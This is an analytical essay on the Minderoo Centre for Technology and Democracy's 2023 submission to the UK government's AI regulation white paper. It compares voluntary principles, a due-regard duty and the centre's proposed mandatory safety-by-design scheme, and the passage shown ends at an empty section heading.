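# The Minderoo Centre's response to the UK's 2023 AI regulation white paper

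## March 2023: the government's proposal and the centre that answered it

On 29 March 2023 the UK government published a plan to regulate artificial intelligence, initially without passing a new law. The Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy, a research centre at the University of Cambridge, responded with a 12-page submission dated 20 June. The centre accepted the basic approach of having existing regulators oversee AI in their own fields, but objected that the government's principles for AI were too vague and that nobody would have to follow them.

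The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) set out the plan in a white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023). A white paper describes what a UK government intends to do, often before it asks Parliament for legislation, and has no legal force. Governments often attach a consultation, which invites the public to answer a list of questions by a deadline. Ministers normally publish a response, but they need not do what the replies recommend. The white paper built on a policy paper that the Office for Artificial Intelligence, a government unit, had published in July 2022. More than 130 organisations and individuals had commented on that earlier paper.

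### What the government proposed

DSIT started from the view that existing UK law covered AI, but only in part. Laws on equality, data protection, product safety and consumer rights all applied to some uses of AI, and different regulators enforced them. An insurer that used AI to set premiums might have to work out what four or five sets of rules required. Some risks fell outside every regulator's remit.

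There is no agreed definition of AI, so DSIT identified two characteristics that make it hard to regulate. The first is adaptivity. Developers train a system on data, and it picks up patterns that people often cannot see and sometimes abilities that its programmers did not plan, which makes its results hard to explain. The second is autonomy. Some systems make decisions without a person's express intent or continuing control, which makes it hard to say who is responsible. A medical triage system can have both characteristics. It predicts a patient's condition from health records and may recommend treatment directly to the patient, and if the advice is wrong, it may be unclear who is liable. DSIT chose not to set a legal definition of AI because it planned no blanket rules for particular technologies and so saw no need for one.

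DSIT wanted to regulate the use of AI, so a chatbot that sorts customer queries for an online clothes shop should not face the same rules as a similar chatbot that helps to diagnose patients. It would not label whole sectors as high risk, because even in critical infrastructure some software only spots superficial scratches on machinery. Regulators were also to consider the benefits lost by not using AI, for example in healthcare.

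Five principles would guide them, building on an earlier set from the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation:

- Safety, security and robustness: AI systems should work reliably and safely throughout their lives, and the people responsible should keep identifying and managing the risks.
- Appropriate transparency and explainability: the relevant people should know when, how and why an organisation is using AI, and should be able to understand its decisions to a degree that fits the risk.
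- Fairness: AI systems should not undermine legal rights, discriminate unfairly or create unfair market outcomes.
- Accountability and governance: there should be effective oversight of AI, and clear lines of accountability for it.
- Contestability and redress: where appropriate, people should be able to contest an AI decision that harms them or creates a material risk of harm.

DSIT ruled out a new AI regulator, which it thought would cause confusion and get in the way of the existing ones. The existing regulators would interpret the principles for their own fields, mostly by issuing guidance, and would use the powers they already had. DSIT illustrated this with an invented firm, Good AI Recruitment Limited, whose software shortlists job applicants and might discriminate against groups that employers have rarely hired. With the government's encouragement, the equality regulator, the data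 protection regulator and the inspectorate for employment agencies would write joint guidance, which the firm would then follow. The guidance might cover what information the firm should provide, how to check for bias and how applicants could challenge a result. Existing equality law would bind the firm throughout, but the new part of the scheme was voluntary, since the regulators could decide not to write the guidance and the principles placed no legal obligation on the firm.

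To coordinate the regulators, DSIT proposed seven central functions, which government would perform at first. Officials would monitor whether the framework worked, help regulators apply the principles consistently, keep a register of AI risks across the economy and scan for new developments. They would also educate businesses and the public, keep the UK's approach compatible with those of other countries, and support innovators, partly through a "sandbox", in which regulators help firms bring new products to market or test them under supervision. DSIT left open whether an independent body might do this work better in the longer term.

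Large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, did not fit well into a framework that divided AI among regulators by use. They are a type of foundation model, which developers train on vast amounts of data and can then adapt to many tasks. DSIT thought such models were unlikely to fall directly within any single regulator's remit, but it judged specific action premature and proposed to monitor them closely. The framework also left out access to data and computing power, sustainability, and the balance of rights between AI developers and the people who produce the content they use.

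### Guidance first, and perhaps a duty later

The five principles would not initially be set out in an Act of Parliament, so a regulator could not fine a company merely for ignoring them. Under its rough timetable, DSIT would issue the principles to regulators within six months, with initial guidance on using them. Over the following six months, it would encourage the main regulators to publish their own guidance. After a year or more, it would have a first version of every central function running and would publish a monitoring report, including a view on whether the framework needed legislation.

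After that, DSIT expected to introduce a duty on regulators to have due regard to the principles. The timing given was "when parliamentary time allows", a phrase UK governments use for bills they intend to bring forward but will not put a date on.

This duty would have required a regulator to take the principles into account and be able to show that it had done so, but not to act on each one. It could, for example, have considered the fairness principle and lawfully concluded that its sector needed no new measures. The duty would have applied only to regulators, not to the companies that make or use AI. DSIT would drop the idea if monitoring suggested that the framework worked well enough without it. But it did not plan to publish proposals for how to measure that, including any thresholds for stepping in, until six to twelve months after the white paper, so people answering the consultation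 had to judge the plan without knowing what would count as failure.

DSIT argued for going slowly because rigid new requirements could burden businesses, hold back AI and make it harder for the government to respond as the technology changed. Small companies would feel the burden most, and almost 90% of businesses in the UK's AI sector were small or very small. It also argued that regulators knew their own sectors and could tailor the principles to them. Sir Patrick Vallance, who had reviewed the regulation of new technologies for the government, had warned that rushed rules risked stifling innovation, and DSIT wanted more evidence before it legislated. It reported that industry strongly supported a non-statutory start.

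The point about speed is a good one, since ministers can rewrite guidance much faster than Parliament can amend an Act. Industry's support is weaker evidence, because the firms that preferred flexibility would have borne much of the cost of binding rules. DSIT recorded the objections and offered the possible duty in response. Some businesses and regulators wanted DSIT to go further, some regulators worried they lacked the legal basis to consider the principles at all, and some respondents to the 2022 policy paper feared that a non-statutory scheme would be unenforceable.

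Although one of the principles was about redress for people harmed by AI systems, DSIT stated that its initial approach "will not create new rights or new routes to redress at this stage". Regulators would explain the routes that already existed. A job applicant unfairly rejected by software would still have to rely on the Equality Act 2010 or data protection law. DSIT conceded that consumer law might not give enough protection to people who bought products containing AI, and that it was unclear how far the general law on civil wrongs would fill the gap. It also declined to change who bears legal responsibility along the chain from developer to user, saying it was too soon to decide.

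### The centre and the author

The centre formally launched in September 2021, less than two years before it answered the consultation. The Minderoo Foundation, an Australian philanthropic organisation, funded it as part of a network of research centres it was setting up to "re-balance power in a networked world" (Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy, *Annual report 2021-2022*, 2022). The centre is part of CRASSH, Cambridge's research centre for the arts, social sciences and humanities. It began with four themes: public understanding of digital technology, work, the environment, and trust. Gina Neff, a sociologist, came from the Oxford Internet Institute to be its executive director (Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy, *Professor Gina Neff appointed to lead the Minderoo Centre*, 2021).

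The centre was small, with a core team of ten by March 2024 and some project money from public research funders, according to the Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy's *Annual Report 2023-2024* (2024). Neff wrote in that report that the centre existed "to shift the balance of power around digital technologies". A national directory entry, Mapping the Arts and Humanities' *Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy*, describes its researchers as believing that technology companies' uncontrolled accumulation of power threatens democracy and the planet. Given these views, the centre's preference for binding rules over voluntary ones is unsurprising, and its submission has to be judged on its arguments.

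The centre had made some of those arguments before. In October 2021 it ran a workshop with the parliamentary committee examining the draft Online Safety Bill, and afterwards sent the committee written evidence. The subject was "safety by design", the idea that companies should build protection against harm into a service from the start. The centre says the committee took up many of its recommendations, including clear definitions of harm and clarity about the regulator's powers. In its 2023 AI submission, the centre returned to safety by design and again asked for precise terms and a regulator able to enforce them.

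Ann Kristin Glenster wrote that submission as the centre's Senior Policy Advisor on Technology Governance and Law. The centre submitted it in its own name, so it represents the centre's position as well as hers. In January 2024, Neff also took part in a civil society consultation on the white paper with the Secretary of State and DSIT staff.

The centre still exists in 2026, with the same name and executive director. Neff's professorship is now at Queen Mary University of London. The university's profile, *Gina Neff*, lists a publication from 2026, still gives her Cambridge directorship and calls the centre an independent research centre. This is good evidence that the name and leadership have not changed, but it does not show whether the staff or funding have.

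### The submission

The Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy's submission is dated about a day before the consultation closed at 11.45pm on 21 June 2023. The Office for Artificial Intelligence, which had published the 2022 policy paper, collected the replies. On 27 June the centre put its submission, *Written evidence submitted to Office for Artificial Intelligence on AI regulation* (2023), on its website with a short summary.

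Glenster (2023), in *Written evidence for the Office for Artificial Intelligence*, grouped the questions as DSIT had done and answered each group with one or more of eight main points.

| Consultation questions | Subject | Main points in the submission |
|---|---|---|
| 1–6 | The five principles, transparency and redress | 1. Clear and mandatory principles; 2. Transparency and explainability standards; 3. Published risk assessments; 4. Human-centric principles |
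| 7–8 | The duty to have due regard | 5. Mandatory safety by design in its place |
| 9–14 | Central functions | 6. Clear mandates and resources |
| 15–18 | Monitoring and evaluation | 7. Evidence from civil society and academia |
| L1–L2 | Legal responsibility for AI | 8. Specific principles, mandatory in law, with safety by design |
| 19–22, L3, F1–F3, S1–S4 | Regulators' capabilities, non-regulatory tools, final thoughts, businesses' own risk management, foundation models, sandboxes | None |

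The consultation had 33 questions if the two parts of L2 count separately, and the submission covers 21 of them. Some of the omissions are understandable, since question 19 was for regulators, L3 was for businesses, and a research centre had no particular stake in the design of sandboxes. Leaving out the questions on foundation models mattered more, because DSIT seemed least sure about this part of its plan. It had asked what difficulties these models would pose for regulators determining who is legally responsible for AI outcomes, and whether measuring the computing power behind the models could help to govern them. Glenster also skipped question 20, on whether a shared team of AI experts could fill gaps in regulators' knowledge, even though she complained elsewhere that DSIT had not explained how regulators would get the capacity they needed.

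Glenster quotes question 1 as asking whether a requirement to disclose the use of AI would "adequately ensure" transparency, but the main text of the white paper has "improve". She copied the wording from the list of questions at the back of the original March PDF, the UK Government's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*. A stakeholder pointed out errors in that list, and the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) changed the wording to "improve" on 4 July, after the consultation had closed. DSIT called the errors minor on the white paper's web page, *AI regulation* (2023), but a respondent could easily agree that disclosure would improve transparency and still deny that it would adequately ensure it. Glenster was answering the stronger wording when she argued that organisations should also have to explain how their systems reach decisions.

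## June 2023: the case for making the principles legally binding

The centre accepted the use of existing regulators, which Glenster called "a sensible approach". But she objected that regulators with little time and money would put voluntary principles last, and that nobody outside could make them prioritise the principles. She wanted Parliament to write the five principles into law in more specific terms, and regulators to have the power to fine organisations that ignored the principles.

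### Why voluntary principles would lose out

UK regulators get their powers and duties from Acts of Parliament, and a court can overrule them if they neglect those duties or exceed those powers. Ministers would have asked regulators to apply the principles in addition to these legal duties. Glenster expected regulators to do so only after dealing with their other priorities, which already exceeded their resources. She also saw a risk of judicial review, in which a court examines whether a public body has acted lawfully. If an Act left a regulator little discretion, a company could argue that the regulator had no right to apply an extra principle.

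The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's own documents support her on this point. The department acknowledged in a footnote to the white paper that a regulator enforcing a principle beyond its existing powers might face a legal challenge. Its *UK Artificial Intelligence Regulation Impact Assessment* (2023), which accompanied the white paper, added that existing law would take precedence wherever it conflicted with the fairness principle.

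Glenster also argued that the principles depend on one another, so regulators should have to enforce all of them. She gave no example, but the white paper contains one. DSIT treated transparency as a precondition for redress, and someone who does not know why software rejected them will struggle to contest the decision. Yet DSIT let regulators decide how to apply the principles, so a regulator could promote redress while neglecting the transparency it depends on.

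Enforcing every principle at once is difficult because the principles can conflict. DSIT pointed out that checking whether an algorithm is fair may require sensitive personal data about the people it is used to assess. Glenster saw such conflicts as a reason for more precise definitions. She also proposed an exception for cases where departing from a principle is proportionate. Her scheme needs this exception because definitions alone will not remove every conflict.

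Glenster supported her complaint about vagueness by citing a consultation response from five legal academics at the University of Bristol, including Charlesworth and Fotheringham. *What are the main shortcomings of the ‘pro-innovation approach to AI regulation’* argued that the principles would be hard to turn into enforceable requirements and that the limited legislation DSIT had in mind would not equip regulators to enforce them. Making the principles binding without making them clearer would also have been unfair to companies, which could have been fined for breaking rules they could not interpret. Glenster proposed tying each principle to specific legal provisions and having regulators write standards that organisations could measure themselves against.

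She chose a weak example of the vagueness when she said it was unclear whether fairness included a commitment to avoid bias and discriminatory outcomes. DSIT expected regulators to treat discriminatory results as unfair, and named the Equality Act 2010 as one law that such results could break. Her question about whether fairness also required a diverse workforce of developers was stronger, because DSIT did not address it. A better example was in the white paper's annex, where DSIT told regulators to decide where fairness was relevant and added that it might not always be. Equality law would still bind companies, but it was unclear what fairness would require beyond existing law.

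Finally, she argued that telling people an organisation uses AI would not earn their trust unless they could rely on regulators and courts to uphold the other principles. She doubted that international agreements, which DSIT also emphasised, would give them that assurance, because British citizens might be unable to enforce the agreements in domestic courts or might find doing so too slow and expensive.

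### Too weak and too late

DSIT's possible remedy was a duty on regulators to have due regard to the principles, which Glenster rejected as too weak. The white paper supports her view, since DSIT would have let a regulator consider a principle and then do nothing.

In DSIT's impact assessment, officials acknowledged more openly that the duty would create no new obligations for companies, enforcement powers or fines. They gave the example of an AI supplier that acts unfairly but breaks no existing law. The regulator could not punish the supplier and could only tell the government that its own powers fell short. But officials expected the duty to lead regulators to give higher priority to suspected breaches of the law that also went against a principle, and thought it might lead some companies to change their behaviour to avoid stricter rules later.

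Glenster's second objection was that harmful systems would already be in use by the time the government had tested the voluntary scheme and found time in Parliament for a duty. Officials conceded that there would be a delay between a new risk appearing and a law to address it, but on balance they judged this acceptable. Glenster also predicted that stricter rules for particular sectors would come before the duty and make it less useful. She offered no evidence for this, and such rules would have met part of her own demand.

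For these reasons she thought that companies, regulators and the public would see the duty as "little more than a tick-box exercise". UK experience suggests this was too pessimistic. Public bodies already have a similar duty, to have due regard to the need to eliminate discrimination. In 2020 the Court of Appeal held that South Wales Police had breached it by not doing enough to check whether its facial recognition software was biased by race or sex. Courts can therefore enforce this kind of duty against a body that has not properly considered the issue. But they do not normally tell a body that has considered it what to decide, so the weakness in DSIT's proposal remains.

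Glenster wrote that organisations must have regard to the principles, but the duty would have applied only to regulators. She also wrongly called it a "duty of care", which is a legal obligation to avoid carelessly harming others. Both errors make DSIT's proposal sound more demanding than it was, so correcting them strengthens her case.

### How safety by design would work

In place of the duty, Glenster proposed mandatory safety by design. Organisations that develop or use AI would have to show how they had identified and addressed the specific risks of their systems. She spread the details over four of her eight main points and never set them out as one procedure. The order below is therefore an inference:

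1. An organisation explains how it uses AI and how the system reaches decisions about individuals, in terms that the people affected can understand.
2. It publishes a risk assessment.
3. Members of the public and interested groups, such as civil rights organisations, can challenge the assessment before the regulator.
4. The regulator has to review the assessment. If it is inadequate, the regulator issues guidance to that organisation by name.
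5. The regulator can demand an explanation of the safeguards the organisation has adopted, and the public can see this information too.
6. The regulator can fine organisations that do not comply.
7. An organisation can depart from a principle only if its risk assessment shows that doing so is proportionate. The public can challenge this before the regulator, and possibly in court.

The centre's scheme would require companies to act first. A company would have to justify itself in public, and an outsider who disagreed could take the matter to the regulator. DSIT's plan let a company wait for guidance and left the regulator to decide whether a principle mattered in its sector.

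Glenster mentioned risk assessments "approved by the regulators" but did not say whether an organisation would have to wait for approval before using its system. Requiring it to wait would create a licensing scheme rather than a system of checks after the fact. She also did not set out the criteria for proportionality.

The duty to explain decisions is technically difficult to meet because, as DSIT noted, people cannot always understand how an AI system reaches its results. Glenster wanted organisations to build on "emerging XAI standards in law" (XAI means explainable AI), but she cited only an article in the journal *Science Robotics*, which is not a legal standard. Guidance that the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO, the data protection regulator) and the Alan Turing Institute issued in 2021 would have been a better source. It advised organisations on explaining AI decisions to the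 people affected, though it was not a binding standard either.

Glenster made a more serious slip about fines. In her last main point, she asked for powers to fine organisations for "failure to have regard to the principles". Taken literally, this would let a company escape a fine by considering fairness and then doing nothing about it, which is the weakness she had criticised in DSIT's duty. Elsewhere she asked for fines for failing to comply, which fits the rest of her argument.

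### A rejected applicant under three sets of rules

Good AI Recruitment Limited, a firm DSIT invented for the white paper, uses software to shortlist job applicants. Suppose the software has learned from an employer's past choices to mark down people with career gaps, many of them mothers, and it rejects one of these mothers.

Under any of the three schemes, the applicant could bring a claim under the Equality Act 2010. She could also rely on data protection law, which in 2023 restricted important decisions taken entirely by computer and, in some cases, let people ask for a human to step in. The table compares what each scheme would add to these rights. Glenster did not discuss this firm, so the last column is an inference from her general proposals. The applicant's court case against a regulator is also an inference, based on how courts have treated similar duties.

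| | Voluntary principles | Duty to have due regard | The centre's scheme |
|---|---|---|---|
| The firm | May follow guidance on the principles, if regulators write any | Has no new legal obligation, but may get more attention from regulators | Must explain its decisions, publish a risk assessment and show how it has dealt with the risk of bias |
| The regulators | May write joint guidance, or leave a principle aside | Must show that they have considered each principle, but may decide to do nothing | Must review the risk assessment and tell the firm if it is inadequate; can fine the firm |
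| The applicant | Gains no new right | Could ask a court to rule that a regulator ignored its duty | Can see the risk assessment, get an explanation and challenge the assessment before a regulator |

The applicant would mainly gain information. To win a discrimination claim, she would probably need to show that the software puts women at a disadvantage, and the firm holds most of the evidence. A published risk assessment might show whether the firm had tested for this, and she might learn from an explanation that the gap in her career had counted against her. A women's rights group could also challenge the assessment without waiting for a rejected applicant to come forward.

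The duty to have due regard would help her much less. Even if she won a case against the regulator, the court would probably only tell it to consider the principle properly. The regulator could do that and still take no action against the firm.

The centre's scheme would not get her the job either, and Glenster proposed no compensation or right to have a person reconsider an application. A regulator might fine the firm or order it to improve its safeguards, but the applicant would still have to rely on existing law for a remedy of her own. It is also unclear which regulator she should approach, because DSIT expected three to work on guidance for recruitment and Glenster referred only to "the appropriate regulator".

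As of June 2026, existing workplace rules still left the harms of AI at work largely unaddressed, according to the Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI's *Regulating AI at Work* (2026). One of those harms was that organisations made worse decisions because people did not understand how AI systems reach their decisions.

### Could regulators already stop harmful AI?

Glenster claimed that the framework had no mechanisms to "ban or suppress harmful AI once it has been released". The white paper indeed gave regulators no new power to withdraw a system, but DSIT's plan relied on their existing powers, some of which were considerable.

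The ICO is the clearest example. It can order an organisation that breaks data protection law to stop processing personal data altogether. Such an order would shut down Good AI Recruitment's software, which cannot work without applicants' details. The ICO can also fine organisations for breaking that law or disobeying its orders, as it explains in *The infringements of UK GDPR and DPA 2018*.

In February 2024 the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) ordered Serco Leisure and associated organisations to stop using facial recognition and fingerprint scanning to monitor attendance. They had unlawfully processed the biometric data of more than 2,000 employees at 38 leisure facilities, according to the ICO's *Serco Leisure Operating Limited and relevant associated Trusts* (2024). The order came eight months after the Minderoo Centre's submission, but the ICO's power to issue it dates from 2018.

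The ICO can use these powers only when an organisation has broken data protection law, so it could not act against a chatbot that gave dangerous advice while handling personal data lawfully. *AI regulation in the UK*, a guide by the law firm Stephenson Harwood, points out that the UK also has no list of banned uses of AI like the one in the European Union's AI Act. Glenster's claim that there was no power to stop harmful AI goes too far, but she would have been right to say that the power was patchy and depended on which law a system broke.

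### Low-risk uses, costs and missing regulators

Glenster set no threshold for her scheme. Her wording covers all organisations "developing and using AI", which would include an online clothes shop whose chatbot sorts customer queries. The shop could depart from a principle where that was proportionate, but it would need a risk assessment to do so, so the exception would not save it much work.

The government had already rejected minimum requirements for all AI systems. In DSIT's impact assessment, officials argued that these would burden businesses without focusing on the biggest risks. They estimated that 431,671 UK businesses had adopted AI. If each had to publish a risk assessment and regulators had to review them all, the assessments most in need of attention could wait a long time. Glenster could have avoided this by limiting her scheme to decisions with serious consequences, such as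 those about jobs, loans or medical treatment.

She gave no estimate of costs. DSIT put the yearly cost to business at £18.4 million for voluntary principles and £29.7 million for the duty combined with central functions. A regime modelled on the draft EU AI Act, with a new central regulator, would cost £834.3 million. The centre's scheme differed from all three. Like the EU model, it would place binding requirements on companies, but it would keep the existing regulators and did not sort systems by level of risk, so the EU model's figure is a poor guide to its cost.

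The estimates are also rough and lopsided. Officials conceded that they could not predict the effects accurately. They put a monetary value on only one benefit, extra demand for AI from greater public trust, so the totals leave out the harm that stricter rules might prevent. They did expect the EU-style regime to benefit consumers most.

Another gap concerns activities that no regulator oversees. In England and Wales, only six kinds of legal work are reserved for authorised people, and DSIT pointed out that AI services could write wills or contracts without oversight from a legal regulator. Glenster did not say who would review the risk assessment of an AI will-writing service. *Regulating AI in the UK* (2023), the Ada Lovelace Institute's review of the government's plans, drew on independent legal analysis, which found that data protection and equality law often failed to protect people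 or give them effective redress where no regulator had clear oversight. Many had to go to court, which is slow and expensive, according to Computer Weekly's *‘Significant gaps’ in UK AI regulation, says Ada Lovelace Institute*.

A later draft law on AI in the workplace shows how a scheme like the centre's could be made more precise. The Trades Union Congress (TUC), the UK's federation of trade unions, set up the project to draft it in September 2023. The centre helped to administer the project, but the policy was the TUC's. *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation and Employment Rights) Bill*, by Allen and Masters, would apply most of its obligations only to "high-risk" decisions, those that could have legal or similarly significant effects on a worker or jobseeker. An employer would have to assess the risks before using AI for such decisions, and again at least every 12 months. Ministers could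 exempt very small businesses.

The draft would also give the rejected applicant the personal remedies missing from the submission. She could demand an explanation of her case and have a person reconsider it, and she could enforce these rights in an employment tribunal, where each side ordinarily pays its own costs. If she claimed discrimination, the employer would have to prove that the system had not discriminated, unless it could show that it had not built or altered the system and had audited it thoroughly. The TUC published the draft in April 2024 without government backing, as the law firm Linklaters noted in *What might AI regulation in the UK workplace look like*. The draft covers only employment, so it would not help the customer of an AI will-writing service.

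## June 2023: public interest, market power and oversight

In her fourth main point, Glenster argued that DSIT had planned for companies to innovate but had no plan for AI that served the public. Public bodies might then have to buy essential systems from a few powerful suppliers. She warned that the gap between companies' access to AI and everyone else's would become "a democratic problem". Her sixth and seventh points were about who should oversee the framework and how those overseers would get the information they needed.

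### Who the framework was for

None of the five principles mentions human oversight of AI or benefit to people as an overall goal. The accountability principle includes "effective oversight", but does not require a human to provide it. The omission is odd because DSIT built its principles on the OECD's, which include human-centred values and good outcomes for people and the planet. DSIT did list human rights and societal well-being among the values AI could threaten, and it wanted regulators to take AI's benefits into account. Glenster's point still holds, because the principles don't specify who should receive those benefits.

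Glenster also objected that DSIT had left computing power, sustainability and access to data out of the framework. DSIT was dealing with some of these issues elsewhere. For example, it had announced £900 million for a research computing facility and a supercomputer able to run large AI models. Keeping the issues separate is defensible, since a medical regulator can do little about a shortage of computing power. But data and computing power largely determine who can build advanced AI. Glenster complained that DSIT had not explained how its framework would help anyone except established technology companies, most of them foreign-owned.

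DSIT had a partial answer. It expected clearer rules to save small companies time and money, and planned to aim its sandbox at start-ups and other smaller businesses. These measures might help a small British company bring a product to market, but they would not pay for the computing power to build one. Glenster's own scheme could also have favoured large companies, because a compulsory risk assessment takes up a larger share of a small company's budget.

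Glenster also argued that DSIT wanted public trust mainly so that people would accept AI and the industry would grow. She took this point from Charlesworth and colleagues at Bristol, whose *Response to the UK's March 2023 White Paper* (2023) was a day older than her submission. The white paper largely supports this criticism. DSIT called trust "a critical driver for AI adoption" and wanted to foster it "in order to promote and encourage its uptake". But DSIT also proposed to earn trust by addressing risks and protecting fundamental values, and wanting people to use AI is compatible with wanting it to be safe.

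The two aims diverge when people already trust a harmful system, because a government that values trust only for increasing uptake then has little reason to step in. The Bristol academics' criticism is an interpretation of how DSIT justified its policy, not evidence of how much people trusted AI or whether the policy would leave them less safe.

Glenster gave workplace surveillance as an example of a threat to fundamental rights that any AI framework should cover. She cited *Watching me, watching you* (Parkes, 2023), a report for the Institute for Public Policy Research (IPPR), a progressive think tank. Parkes could not assess the white paper, which came out two days after his report. He quoted polling in which the share of UK workers who reported being monitored rose from 53% in 2020 to 60% in 2021, and cited a review of earlier studies that linked surveillance to more stress and lower job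 satisfaction.

This is reasonable evidence that monitoring was common and could do harm, but the polling covered all monitoring, with or without AI. Parkes acknowledged that nobody systematically collected data on who was being monitored. He estimated which groups were most exposed from risk factors, such as having little control over one's work or no union. Young workers scored worst on these, but that does not show how many of them were monitored.

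DSIT's principles applied to every sector, so they did not exclude workplace surveillance. Parkes thought the existing data protection law was strong on paper but weak in relying on employers' judgement and good faith. Employers had to assess the risks of the most intrusive monitoring, but they did not have to publish the assessment or even show it to their workers. Glenster did not use this finding, although it supports her demand for published risk assessments better than anything she cited for it.

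### Dependence on a few suppliers

Glenster feared that technology companies could hold public functions "hostage" by imposing unreasonable prices or terms, especially where critical infrastructure depended on their AI. She gave no example, but one of DSIT's illustrations of AI's benefits shows how it might happen. Radiologists double-check every mammogram, and the NHS was working with a British company to test whether AI could do the second check. If it could, and hospitals stopped employing enough radiologists to do that check themselves, they would struggle to refuse a steep price rise when the contract came up for renewal. If the company had trained its system on NHS scans, the NHS would also be paying for something its patients' data had helped to create. Glenster complained that the framework did not protect public data used in this way, or require companies to share data in the public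 interest.

Glenster based her economic argument on *Governing artificial intelligence in the public interest*, a 2022 working paper by Mazzucato, Schaake, Krier and Entsminger. She quoted its prediction that AI investment will "naturally tend toward capital-rich environments" and not towards unmet social needs. She also quoted its claim that the private sector is "never incentivised" to fund long-term innovation that could benefit the world but is commercially risky.

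The first claim is plausible, because investors usually expect higher returns from customers who can pay. The second is too strong, and the first page of the white paper's summary contains a counterexample. DeepMind, a London company that Google has owned since 2014, built an AI system that can predict the structure of almost every known protein. Scientists have used it in research on malaria and antibiotic resistance. Both claims are about incentives in general, and neither passage contains data on what British public bodies pay for AI or how easily they can change supplier.

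Glenster also predicted that DSIT's framework would widen the gap in access to AI between companies on one side and public bodies and civil society on the other. She thought it would eventually undermine "the very functioning of our public institutions". She cited the same working paper, which appeared before the white paper and so could not have measured the framework's effects. She did not explain why an expensive contract threatens democracy. One likely reason is that voters can replace the politicians who run a public service, but the new politicians can change little if a supplier controls the system.

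Better evidence of dependence was available than the general claims Glenster quoted. DSIT acknowledged that relatively few organisations developed foundation models, while many more businesses built on them. In April 2023 Ofcom, the communications regulator, provisionally found that Amazon and Microsoft together had 60–70% of the UK cloud computing market and that customers could find it hard to switch. This evidence does not show that a supplier had exploited a public body over AI, but it makes Glenster's fear more credible.

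Glenster's main remedy was stronger competition law. DSIT included "unfair market outcomes" in its fairness principle and expected regulators to take competition law into account, but it proposed no new powers. Glenster did not mention a separate bill, introduced in April 2023, that would give the competition regulator more power over the largest digital companies.

Competition cases are slow, but a public body can protect itself earlier through its contracts, for example by limiting future price rises or securing the right to move its data to another supplier. Glenster proposed no such terms, even though her argument was about the public sector as a customer.

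### Who would oversee the framework

Glenster supported DSIT's central functions but wanted them to be stronger. The table sets her proposals beside DSIT's plans.

| | DSIT's plan | Glenster's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Central functions | Government runs them at first | Clear mandates and proper funding |
| Enforcement | Support regulators and identify gaps in their powers and skills | Power to make regulators plan how they will enforce the principles |
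| Regulators' work | Encourage guidance, including joint guidance | Publish all of it on one central platform |
| Outside evidence | Consult industry, academia, civil society and the public | Make more use of academic and civil society evidence |
| Information from companies | No new powers to demand it | Legal powers to obtain it, and oversight of researchers' access to data |
| Tests of success | Whether the framework reduces risks and supports innovation | Wider goals too, such as sustainability and reducing inequality |

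DSIT had already promised to seek much of the outside evidence Glenster asked for. It said it would bring in trade unions, advocacy groups and academics, and would seek out "seldom heard voices" when it evaluated the framework. Her complaint that DSIT paid too little attention to academic research was therefore overstated, at least as a description of its plans. But DSIT would choose whom to consult, and it did not commit to acting on their views.

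The information powers would have added more, because an academic can say little about a recruitment system if its owner will not reveal how it works. Glenster expected companies to refuse requests for this information by citing confidentiality or intellectual property, and she wanted the law to clarify when "interested parties" could compel them to answer. She did not say who would count as an interested party, or how the law would protect genuine trade secrets and personal data.

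The European Union had already addressed a similar problem in its Digital Services Act of 2022. Approved researchers can obtain data from the largest online platforms to study certain risks, and a platform can ask to amend a request that would expose its trade secrets. A British version for AI would also have needed a way to approve researchers.

Glenster's proposal to compel regulators conflicts with a concern raised by Charlesworth and colleagues at Bristol, on whom she relied heavily. Many regulators operate at arm's length from ministers so that politicians cannot steer individual cases. DSIT said its central functions would not undermine this independence, but the Bristol academics doubted it and called the plan "ministerially-dictated". Government would run the central functions at first, so Glenster's new power would initially have given ministers more influence over regulators. Giving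 the power to an independent body would have avoided this. DSIT had left that option open for the longer term, but Glenster did not suggest it.

Glenster also repeated the Bristol academics' complaint that nobody had mapped what each regulator could do. DSIT planned to look for gaps in regulators' remits and powers once the framework was running, which was late because the framework depended on those powers.

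Glenster's argument about money was stronger. DSIT had found that many regulators might lack technical expertise in AI, or knowledge of how companies were using it. A regulator forced to write an enforcement plan would achieve little without staff to carry it out. But she did not estimate the cost, or answer the consultation's question about which existing organisations might take on some of the work.

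DSIT justified its central function for international work largely as a way to help British companies trade abroad, which supports Glenster's doubts about relying on international agreements to protect people. But apart from the right to challenge risk assessments, she did not specify which rights people should be able to enforce in UK courts.

### Government decisions, elections and foundation models

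Glenster treated the public sector mainly as a buyer of AI and a holder of valuable data, but her scheme would presumably also have applied to public bodies that use AI to help decide who receives a benefit or whom the police stop. She did not discuss who would review a government department's risk assessment, or whether it makes sense to fine a department when taxpayers would bear the cost.

Sanchez-Graells (2023), one of the Bristol academics, had already argued in *UK's 'pro-innovation approach' to AI regulation won't do* that the government was unwilling to protect citizens from its own use of AI. He pointed out that much of the public sector had no regulator, or only one with a narrow mandate, and favoured a dedicated authority for public sector AI. Human rights law and the equality duty on public bodies offered some protection, but DSIT added no binding safeguards, and transparency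 rules for government departments came only later.

The centre had strong evidence on this subject. The Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy's *A Sociotechnical Audit* (2022) set out minimum ethical and legal standards for police use of facial recognition and tested three British deployments against them, all of which failed. The centre posted a conference paper on the audit on 19 June 2023, and the submission is dated the next day. Glenster mentioned neither the audit nor the paper. The audit would have given her a British example of a public body putting rights at risk with AI, and a model of the outside scrutiny she wanted.

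Glenster also wrote nothing about elections, although DSIT had warned that AI-generated disinformation could undermine trust in democratic institutions. The campaign group Connected by Data named the health of democratic processes among its main concerns in its own response. Glenster could easily have raised elections, because the consultation asked whether the five principles covered the risks of AI and what was missing from them. Her argument about democracy dealt only with economic power and the state of public institutions.

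Leaving out foundation models weakened that argument most, because so few organisations supplied them. DSIT had put off the question of liability and warned that giving these models' developers too much responsibility would hamper innovation. A council that bought a product built on someone else's model might therefore depend on a developer it had no contract with and no clear way to hold responsible.

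## February 2024 to December 2026: what became of the recommendations

The government published its response to the consultation on 6 February 2024. It kept the principles non-binding and put off a decision on the duty to have due regard. Five months later Labour won power, having promised binding rules for a few large AI developers, but by December 2026 ministers still had no timetable for an AI law.

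### How the centre's views compared with other responses

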